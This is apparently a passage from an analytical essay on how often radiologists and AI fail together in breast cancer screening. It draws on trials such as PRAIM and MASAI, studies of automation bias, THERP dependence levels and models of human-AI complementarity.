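Radiologists chose for each case whether to use the AI, and some used its viewer to read the examinations it had tagged "normal", then switched to other software for the rest. Correcting for this habit more than doubled the difference between the detection rates, which were 6.4 and 6.0 before adjustment. Random assignment would have been better, but it is reassuring that the correction showed almost no effect, as it should, when Eisemann and colleagues tested it on a placebo comparison (0.8%, from −9.9% to 11.6%).

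Ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Some of these cases would never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Safety net displayed an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
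| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert for about one woman in 117, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. At the rates reported for the ImageChecker, readers saw roughly two prompts per woman, and about one prompt in 250 fell on a cancer. Radiologists in PRAIM therefore had much less reason than ImageChecker readers to treat the software as a source of false alarms.

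Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 cancers as ones that radiologists would otherwise have missed. That count may be slightly too high, because the second radiologist could have found some of them. A radiologist who expects an alert might also let a borderline case pass, as the clinicians in Gadala's thesis seem to have done. The alert would then count as a "rescue" even though the AI had encouraged the lapse. Unlike the count of rescues, the comparison of detection rates accounts for that effect.

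Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, more than half of the total. These rejections were correct unless some of the women had cancer, in which case the system missed cancers that its alerts had flagged. Determining the value of r requires two to three years of follow-up.

The "normal" tag worked differently, because radiologists could see it in their list before they opened the case, so it could reassure them as a blank printout had. The AI also processed the control group's images without showing anyone the results, so the same kind of case can be compared with and without the tag.

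| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | Tag available | No tag shown |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists found fewer cancers where the tag was available, as one would expect if it made them less careful. But they also recalled more of these women, which is hard to explain if the tag simply reassured them. A difference in cancers this large would arise by chance about one time in 15, and these raw counts are not adjusted for differences between the radiologists who used the AI and those who did not. Even at face value, the loss is about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

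Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. It is unclear from these times whether they searched the tagged images less thoroughly or those images were easier to read. There are no reading times for the control group.

### Clearing cases without a reader

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. The only additional misses in this calculation are cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed don't affect the result, which is the benefit of shared difficulty in the invented example.

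*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spanish trial that tested the idea prospectively. The trial enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and applied two strategies to every examination. In one, two radiologists read it in the usual way. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk cases alone, and radiologists read the rest with AI support. Because every examination also received the usual reading, radiologists could catch cancers in cases the AI had cleared.

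The abstract on cancer.fr (2026) reports a workload reduction of 63.6%. Overall, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls also rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed its test of non-inferiority on recall. Detection and recalls both increased on ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same on tomosynthesis, which produces layered images.

Clearing cases also changes the mix of cases that radiologists read. If they read only 36% of examinations, and these include nearly all the cancers, cancer becomes almost three times as common among the cases they read, at about 20 per 1,000. Evans and colleagues found that readers miss fewer cancers when cancer is common. Higher prevalence may have contributed to both the extra detections and the extra recalls in Spain, although the AI's marks may also have contributed. An analyst who predicted H from readers' performance on the full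 range of cases would miss this effect.

Sarah Verboom and her colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands proposed a different division of work in August 2025. Their AI estimates the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the uncertainty is low, its recall decision is used without a radiologist's reading; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of this strategy on 41,469 old Dutch examinations, with half used to set the thresholds and half to test them. It reports that the AI could decide 38% of cases without a meaningful change in detection (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000) or recall (23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000). The study used recorded decisions, so it does not show how radiologists would behave if they read only cases with uncertain AI results.

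### Cancers that both miss

Verboom's study gives direct evidence that some cases are hard for both people and machines. The area under the curve, which measures how well scores separate cancers from other cases (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.96 when the AI was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists "also made more mistakes" on the uncertain examinations. Dense breasts were more common in those examinations.

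The hybrid strategy sends human readers the cases on which they are weakest. This can still be sensible if the AI is also weaker on those cases, but a screening service should not expect the readers to perform as well on them as they do on average.

The cases on which the AI was certain also suggest that it and radiologists miss many of the same cancers. In those cases, the AI would have detected 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. Yet the strategy would have lost only one cancer that the radiologists had found. If those figures use the same threshold, the radiologists had also missed nearly all the cancers that the AI confidently missed.

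In Norwegian data from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a commercial AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but only 44.5% of interval cancers. An older version had given it to 87.1% and 45.0%, respectively. The upgrade therefore improved the AI on cancers that radiologists were already finding but not on those they had missed. Strigini and colleagues had warned in 2003 that a manufacturer could improve a tool's average sensitivity in this way with little benefit to patients.

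For a rough estimate of the covariance, take these percentages and the control group of MASAI, where standard reading missed 26.2% of cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a similar miss rate for Germany, about 28% to 30%. An AI that withholds its top score from 6.5% of the detected cancers and 55.5% of the interval cancers fails on 19.3% of the total. If the failures were independent, both would miss

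0.262 × 0.193 = 0.051

of the cancers. The actual figure would be 0.262 × 0.555 = 0.145, nearly three times as high, and the covariance about 0.095.

The British trial of the ImageChecker gave 0.143 and 0.081. The close match is partly a coincidence, because this calculation combines data from two countries and compares AI with two readers instead of one. It also counts every interval cancer as a miss, which inflates the apparent overlap, because some were invisible or absent on the day of screening and no algorithm could be expected to find them. Still, there is no sign that deep learning has made the errors of people and machines independent.

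The threshold also affects the size of the overlap. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with NHS readers on 115,973 women. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women instead of 5.5%. Although it missed three quarters of the interval cancers, detecting the other quarter is a substantial contribution from a second reader.

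van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at the opposite group, cancers that either a person or the AI had missed but not both. They drew 26 cases from collections with 421 cancers at six European centres and asked 14 radiologists to describe them.

| | 15 cancers missed by AI | 11 cancers missed by people |
|---|---|---|
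| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm |
| Ratings of "no visible lesion" | 29.0% | 15.6% |
| Ratings of "very likely" malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% |

The AI tended to miss small, faint cancers. Radiologists missed larger ones, many of which looked suspicious to other radiologists later. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the radiologists more often overlooked the cancer, while the AI more often misjudged it, giving it a score below the recall threshold, though sometimes close to it. This diversity would be useful because an alert can correct an oversight.

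The evidence is thin, however. Ten of the 11 cancers missed by people came from one centre, in Padua. The stated rule was to choose cases that at least one reader had failed to recall. That should have produced far more than 11, so the researchers may have applied a stricter rule. They also had no independent record of where each cancer was, so some readers credited with finding a cancer that the AI missed may have recalled the woman for a harmless area, as readers in the British trial often did. And because the sample leaves out cancers that readers and the AI both found or both missed, the researchers cannot calculate the covariance from it, even if they add more cases.

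MRI can show cancers that neither readers nor AI can see on a mammogram. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, AI identified women at high risk among those with negative mammograms. Among these women, those who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who did not, according to Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*. The AI only had to select women for a test that fails in different ways from mammography, without finding the cancer itself.

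### Wrong advice from current AI

Clinical trials provide few chances to see what readers do when the AI is wrong about a cancer. In Dratsch's 2023 experiment, radiologists were deliberately given some wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 37 percentage points lower among very experienced radiologists and 60 points lower among inexperienced ones.

These gaps are values of the coherence index, but they mean something different from the 47 points in the British trial. CAD had missed the cancers that were hardest to see, so most of that gap existed without any prompts. An experimenter can prevent this by choosing which cases get wrong suggestions. If those cases were no harder than the others in Dratsch's study, the AI's influence explains nearly all of the gap. Readers' results on the same cases without AI would show whether they were harder.

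The experiment probably overstates how much AI suggestions would sway radiologists in a screening service. Its radiologists had to choose among several categories of suspicion, where a suggestion can easily change the choice, and the first ten suggestions were all correct. PRAIM's radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, so they did not follow the AI automatically. But an alert that contradicts a decision a radiologist has just made is easier to resist than a suggestion shown before the decision.

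Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, and her co-workers used eye tracking in a 2025 experiment to see how AI changes the way radiologists search the images. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, they looked longer at the cancers, and their gaze covered less of the breast.

The City University studies discussed whether prompts make readers search less thoroughly, but they lacked this measurement. A narrower search is efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but it can miss a cancer that lies elsewhere. An average over mostly correct AI output cannot show how often that happens. An experiment would need enough cancers that the AI misses but unaided readers can see, so that researchers could compare gaze and decisions on those cases alone.

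Readers also respond differently to the same system. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) followed 20 American radiologists before and after AI entered clinical use. For one class of examinations, 15 of them recalled more women afterwards. One radiologist's recall rate rose from 13.1% to 20.8%, while a colleague's fell from 9.0% to 6.6% on another class of examinations. These changes may have had other causes, but a service's average recall rate would hide them.

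### The parameters still missing

MASAI measures the failure probability of a whole system under realistic conditions, which the City University group could only estimate. It does not break that probability down into the terms of the formula, so the trial alone is not enough to recalculate the result for a service that has a different mix of cancers or installs a new version of the AI.

| Quantity | Best current evidence | What is missing |
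|---|---|---|
| System's miss rate | MASAI: 19.5% with AI, 26.2% without | Cancers that surfaced later than interval cancers |
| AI's miss rate on cancers that readers find | PRAIM: 45 of 2,881 tagged normal | Results by type of cancer |
| AI's miss rate on cancers that readers miss | Norway: 55.5% outside the top score | How many were visible |
| Rejection of correct alerts (r) | None yet | Follow-up of PRAIM's 1,156 rejected alerts |
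| Reader's miss rate when AI fails (hF) | Experiments with wrong advice | The same quantity in a clinic |

The last row matters most for automation bias, and existing trials could supply some of its data. The rates in MASAI imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Researchers could run the same AI on the control group's screening images, then sort the cancers in both groups, including those found at screening, by the AI's score and marks. If wrong AI output leads readers to miss cancers they would otherwise find, they should miss a larger share of the cancers that the AI failed to mark in the AI group than in the control group.

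That comparison would repeat the 2005 reanalysis with randomly assigned women and ordinary cancer prevalence. It would not separate the effect of wrong marks from the loss of a second reader, because MASAI gave low-scoring cases a single reader. Limiting the comparison to the top-scoring group would avoid this problem, since two radiologists read those cases in both arms. But it would then include only cancers that the AI scored highly and marked in the wrong place or not at all, and there may be very few of these.

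## Estimating the reliability of other human-AI teams

The sequential model can describe any task, not just reading mammograms, in which a machine gives a right or wrong output on each case and a person sees that output before deciding. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues extended this reasoning to alerting tools in general, including collision warnings, patient monitors and software that filters alarms in industrial control rooms.

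The formula also covers a person who supervises a machine that acts on its own. The system then fails if the supervisor lets a machine error through or wrongly overrides a correct action. Suppose the machine errs on 1% of cases, and the supervisor catches 60% of its errors but also overrides 1% of its correct actions. The failure rate is

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0139,

which is worse than the machine's own 1%. This supervisor would have to keep wrong overrides below about 0.6% to reduce the number of failures, although a higher rate might be acceptable if missed errors do more damage than wrong overrides.

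### A procedure and its costs

Take an insurance examiner who decides which claims to investigate for fraud, using an AI that marks suspicious ones. An analyst could estimate how often the two will fail together as follows:

1. Define failure for the examiner and for the AI, separately for missed frauds and for honest claims.
2. Divide the claims into classes, each about equally hard throughout for the examiner and for the AI.
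3. Run the AI on claims with known answers to find how often it fails in each class.
4. Have examiners decide with the AI's output visible, and record how often they fail when it is right and when it is wrong.
5. Have comparable examiners decide the same claims without the AI.
6. Weight the results by how common each class is where the team will work.

Once failure is defined, somebody must do the harder work of establishing the right answer for every claim in the sample, including frauds that no examiner suspected. Mistakes in these reference answers matter most when the AI is accurate. If the AI errs on 1% of cases and the reference answers are wrong on 2%, about two thirds of the AI's apparent errors will be mistakes in the reference answers.

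Counting missed frauds and needless investigations may not be enough to judge the system. Alberdi and colleagues add a third measure, the total number of alarms that people act on, right or wrong, because each one uses resources and most systems can work only if the total stays below a limit. An AI that raised this total might be unusable even if it found more frauds in a test.

Collecting enough AI errors usually takes the most work because they are rare. At an error rate of 1%, the analyst needs about 10,000 cases to collect 100 errors. If examiners fail on half of those, the estimate has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Dividing the errors equally among five classes widens the margin to about 22 points for each class, and narrowing it to 10 again would take 50,000 cases. Having twenty examiners judge the same five errors would also produce 100 decisions, but the analyst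 would learn little about the AI's other errors.

Software can process 10,000 claims quickly, but an examiner who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours. The analyst could save most of that time by showing examiners all 100 of the AI's errors and only 100 of its successes, then putting the AI's true error rate into the formula. But the examiners would find the AI wrong half the time and might stop trusting it. City University's follow-up experiment had a similar weakness, since CAD missed two thirds of the cancers in it. A compromise is to select claims so that the AI is wrong on 10% of them, which means 100 errors need only 1,000 decisions. Showing some examiners an error rate of 5% and others 20% would reveal whether the rate changes how they respond.

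The unaided group shows whether wrong advice did any harm or the cases were simply hard. Its members should not expect advice, since Gadala found that expecting it can change people's first decisions. Detecting small effects takes many decisions. When readers in the British trial could see CAD's output, they missed 2.3 percentage points more of the cancers that CAD had missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size, a study would need about 7,200 independent decisions in each condition. The trial had about 750, all on the same 15 cancers. Using the same people in both conditions reduces the number needed, but they may remember the cases.

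To reweight the results, the analyst needs a sample of cases from the field, sorted into the same classes. For missed frauds, the weights must reflect all frauds, including undetected ones, which ordinary records leave out. The analyst may therefore have to try several plausible mixes of classes and report a range of estimates.

### What separate accuracies cannot tell

A buyer will often know only the AI's accuracy and people's accuracy without it. If the AI fails on a fraction a of the cases and people fail on a fraction b, the fraction on which both fail is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

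For the British readers and CAD, with miss rates of 0.247 and 0.25, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0, where a reader who acted on every correct prompt would miss nothing, to 0.247, where the prompts would not help. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.062, but the trial's figure was 0.143.

When the person and the AI are more reliable, the range of possible joint failure rates is narrower in absolute terms, but multiplying their individual failure rates can be wrong by a larger factor. If each fails on 1% of cases, both may fail together on as many as 1%, while multiplication gives 0.01%.

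Dividing the cancers into classes by difficulty helps because the limits apply within each class. In the trial, unaided readers missed 10% of the 45 easier cancers and 69% of the 15 difficult ones. CAD missed 18% of the easier cancers and, depending on which published count is right, 47% to 73% of the difficult ones. Combining the limits for the two classes raises the lowest possible joint miss rate from 0 to between 0.04 and 0.11. Multiplying the two miss rates within each class and then combining the results gives 0.09 to 0.14, much closer to the actual figure than 0.062. But the classes come from the readers' results in the trial, so a clinic could not sort new patients that way.

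All these limits apply to a person and an AI working separately. Once the person sees the AI's output, the team can do worse than either would alone.

### The dependence levels of THERP

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a similar problem when one operator checks another's work. A widely used method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), deals with it by assigning one of five levels of dependence to each pair of tasks. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give an equation for each level. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations have the same form:

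P(second task fails, given that the first failed) = k + a × (1 − k).

Here k is the probability of failing the second task on its own, and a is the degree of dependence, which is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete dependence. The handbook has matching equations for cases where the first task succeeds.

The table treats CAD as the first task and the reader as the second, with k = 0.247 and a CAD miss rate of 0.25. The last two rows show the trial's results for comparison.

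| | Degree of dependence | Reader misses cancers that CAD missed | Reader misses cancers that CAD prompted | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| Low | 5% | 28.5% | 23.5% | 7.1% |
| Moderate | 14% | 35.5% | 21.2% | 8.9% |
| High | 50% | 62.4% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Trial, prompts hidden | 43% | 57.1% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| Trial, prompts visible | 46% | 59.4% | 12.4% | 14.9% |

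High dependence comes close to the trial's results. Moderate dependence would have underestimated the joint miss rate by more than a third.

Without the trial's data, an analyst would have had to choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing a higher level when two tasks are close in time and space, when they serve related functions, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. A reader and CAD examine the same images for the same purpose, which suggests high dependence, but software and a radiologist have little in common, which suggests a lower level. Their advice to choose the higher level when in doubt would have worked well here.

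However, a single degree of dependence for all cases does not show why the failures are dependent. In the earlier invented example of clear and faint cancers, readers ignored the prompts, and CAD and readers both missed more of the faint cancers. With equal numbers of clear and faint cancers, the degree of dependence is 23%. If nine in ten are clear, it is 12%, although neither the reader nor the software has changed. Among clear cancers alone, or faint cancers alone, it is zero. Applying the 23% figure to the second setting would be wrong for the same reason as applying an average failure rate, because the mix of cases is different.

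The degree of dependence also combines the first task's influence on the second with anything that makes both tasks hard. Swain and Guttmann recognise these as two kinds of dependence but do not find the distinction very useful in practice. They may be right when the aim is to predict how often both tasks fail. But anyone deciding whether to improve the AI needs the distinction, because most of the dependence in the trial was present even when the prompts were hidden.

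THERP also leaves out negative dependence, which Swain and Guttmann consider rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. The method therefore cannot represent an AI that does best on the cases people find hardest, which is the kind designers should want.

The fractions are a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried spacing the levels evenly, but low dependence then made joint failures seem far too likely. They tell analysts to use real data instead of the equations whenever they can. Yang and Park have begun to collect such data from students operating a simplified reactor simulator. They estimate degrees of dependence between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions, but the counts are very small. One of the two 100% estimates comes from a single participant who failed both actions. No first action failed more than about five times, so the method could hardly have produced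 an estimate between 0 and 20%, where THERP's low and moderate levels lie.

### When good advice makes decisions worse

THERP treats the second task as a check on the first. A person with an AI adviser also has to decide whose answer to use. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show how this can go wrong. (The date is that of the online copy. They appear to have written the paper in the late 1980s.)

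In their example, an aid gives the right answer 70% of the time and its user is right 60% of the time without it. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but cannot tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The result is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55,

which is worse than the aid alone or the user alone. A user with no ability to recognise bad advice would do best to accept all of it.

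If the user can partly tell good advice from bad, accepting 70% of the good and 30% of the bad, accuracy rises to 66%, still below the aid's own 70%. In the sequential model, this user fails on 18% of cases when the aid is right and 72% when it is wrong. With these figures, the user would have to accept at least 78% of the good advice and reject at least 78% of the bad to do better than the aid.

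Lehner and colleagues also consider an aid that is right only 55% of the time. If its user accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad, the pair reaches 68% accuracy. An aid with obvious mistakes can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one whose mistakes are hard to recognise. Users who can judge their own ability might instead decide which problems to solve themselves before seeing any advice. If they judge correctly 70% of the time and give the problems they expect to get wrong to the aid that is right 70% of the time, accuracy is 74%.

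They were less worried about users and aids that make the same mistakes. They calculated that accuracy would fall only from 68% to 67% if the aid were right on every problem that the user could solve. But the 68% should be 66%, and the 67% leaves out the penalty for lost time. With the penalty included in both calculations, accuracy falls from 66% to 61%. Overlapping errors reduce accuracy more than the paper suggests, because a user who rejects bad advice has no better answer to give instead.

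Many later experiments have had disappointing results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 370 effects measured in 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites this review for a pattern found in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and fake-review detection. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together tend to do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The article suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and trust human judgement more. Lehner's calculation shows that the same pattern can arise without any of these causes, because people cannot tell which advice is wrong.

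The result also depends on what the team is compared with. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* sets a minimum standard, that people should do at least as well with AI as without it, and a harder one, that the team should also beat the AI alone. A team that beats both the people alone and the AI alone has achieved "complementarity". When the AI is better than the people, they can meet the minimum standard by always following it, but then it is unclear why they are needed. The harder standard doesn't apply to tools that cannot do the job alone. CAD put at least one prompt on most healthy women's mammograms, so nobody could have used its prompts as recall decisions.

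### Errors that people and AI share

A combination of two judgements can be more accurate than either one only if they make different errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this with 4,800 images, many with noise added to make them harder to recognise. People named the object in each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Several image-recognition programs classified the same images, and a statistical model combined the answers in pairs.

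The model estimates how strongly two classifiers' underlying confidence scores are correlated among cases with the same correct answer. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. Combining two equally good classifiers multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. Pairing a person with a program therefore raises the ratio by about 20%, while pairing two people raises it by about 8%. Checking one AI with another may help as little as pairing two people, although these programs are older than today's systems and may not be a good guide to them.

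Diversity does not make up for a weak partner. A human paired with the weakest program did not always do better than two humans. In the model, a classifier adds nothing if its signal is only ρ times as strong as the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the two. For example, at a correlation of 0.4, a partner with a signal 40% as strong adds nothing.

These results show only how much a person and an AI could gain, because a formula weighed their answers and the people never saw the programs' answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* applies a similar model to people and language models, and also learns the correlation from data. A person who receives advice has to weigh the answers without knowing the correlation.

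Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can safely use the AI at all. If the person knows exactly how the AI's answers relate to the truth, any new information in them is useful. If not, the person wants a rule that will help for every relationship that seems possible. In the simplest version of their model, such a rule exists only if

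γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise),

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's answers and the truth. If γ is zero or negative, any δ above zero will do. If errors tend to coincide, the AI must be better or the person worse. For example, if noise accounts for 30% of the variation in someone's judgements and δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.15.

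They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI. Human and GPT-5 errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predicting the results of 43 social science experiments.

The figure of 0.96 probably exaggerates how far people and the AI share particular misconceptions. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a series of yes-or-no events and always say 50%. They will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction every time, so their errors will be perfectly correlated. The condition above concerns errors after allowing for the outcome, which a correlation across all the outcomes does not isolate. The data may also have other problems, because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, and saying 50% every time would have given 0.25 if all the events were yes-or-no.

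Byun and Wilder tried to make the AI's errors less like human errors by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct likely human errors or to argue against the obvious view. The correlation between human and AI errors became negative in only one of 12 tests, when contrarian instructions changed it from 0.22 to −0.34 on the social science experiments. The AI's own squared error rose by about a quarter in that test, but combining its predictions with the human ones gave an error 6% below the best that the human predictions could achieve alone, compared with 3% under the original instructions. The difference is small, but it supports Strigini and colleagues' argument that the most accurate machine is not necessarily the most useful one.

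### Component models or whole-system trials

Medicine usually settles such questions with a trial of the whole system. A randomised trial captures the AI's effects on the people who use it, including effects that nobody thought to model. It does not require researchers to sort cases into classes or estimate how people respond to rare errors. A component model can miss the indirect effects that Strigini and colleagues warned about.

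The case for component models is strongest when failures are rare. Suppose a team fails on 1 case in 1,000, and a proposed change would raise that to 1.2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 430,000 cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Now suppose that nearly all the failures are AI errors that people let through, that the AI errs on 1% of cases, and that the change raises the share of errors people miss from 10% to 12%. Detecting that increase would take about 3,800 AI errors in each condition. If the experimenter mixed these with correct outputs so that one output in ten was wrong, people would have to make 38,000 decisions in each condition, less than a tenth of the number in the trial. But this estimate would be right only if the chosen errors resembled those the AI makes in practice and people did not change how they worked because errors had become ten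 times as common.

A trial also tests one version of the system with one group of users. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its final result on interval cancers in 2026. A hospital that relies on such a result when it installs a newer version has to assume that the AI's errors are no more common than in the trial and no harder for its own readers to catch. These assumptions about the AI and the readers are an implicit model of the team.

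The two approaches can share data, for example if MASAI's investigators ran the AI on the control group's images. Investigators could also test the method itself by publishing a component model's prediction before the trial ends. The 2003 paper does not test the method, because its example uses invented figures.

### Where the method transfers poorly

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity for one task and one set of cases with known right answers. Each case in breast cancer screening has a right answer, even if nobody learns it for years, because a woman either has cancer or does not. But a contract or a piece of software can be acceptable in many forms and flawed in many ways. An AI's draft may also be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so we can't simply say that the AI succeeded or failed.

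An analyst can make the question yes-or-no again by choosing one defect, such as an invented citation or a security flaw, and planting examples in otherwise good drafts, but the result then applies only to that defect. Expert graders could judge whole documents instead, but if two graders disagree about one document in ten, their verdicts cannot establish whether a team fails 1% or 3% of the time. Graders may also pass work that is right for the wrong reason, like the false-target recalls in the British trial.

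Sorting cases into classes is also harder outside medicine. Radiologists already knew that the type of abnormality and the density of the breast affect how hard a cancer is to see. People who use a general-purpose AI often don't know what makes a question hard for it, so they may mistake a hard question for a routine one. The share of people who fail without help measures difficulty, but it is known only for cases that several people have already judged. Some cases in the field may also be unlike anything in the test. If these make up 5% of the total, the team could fail on all of them or none, so the overall failure rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points. This makes the prediction useless for a team that is supposed to fail on 1 case in 1,000.

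Updating the AI can change the proportion of its errors that people miss. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of cases. Four fifths of its errors are obvious, and people miss 10% of them. The rest are subtle, and people miss 80%. Overall, people miss 24% of the errors, so the team fails on 0.24% of cases. An update then removes all the obvious errors, which reduces the AI's error rate to 0.2%. People still miss 80% of the remaining errors, so the team's failure rate falls only to 0.16%. An analyst who still assumes that people miss 24% will predict a rate of 0.048%, less than a third of the true rate.

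An analyst can measure how often a new version errs with little effort by running it on stored cases, provided that the developer has not used those cases for training. To find out whether people will notice the remaining errors, the analyst has to collect a sample of them and test people again. This takes more cases each time the machine improves. Finding 100 errors takes about 10,000 cases at an error rate of 1%, and about 50,000 at 0.2%.
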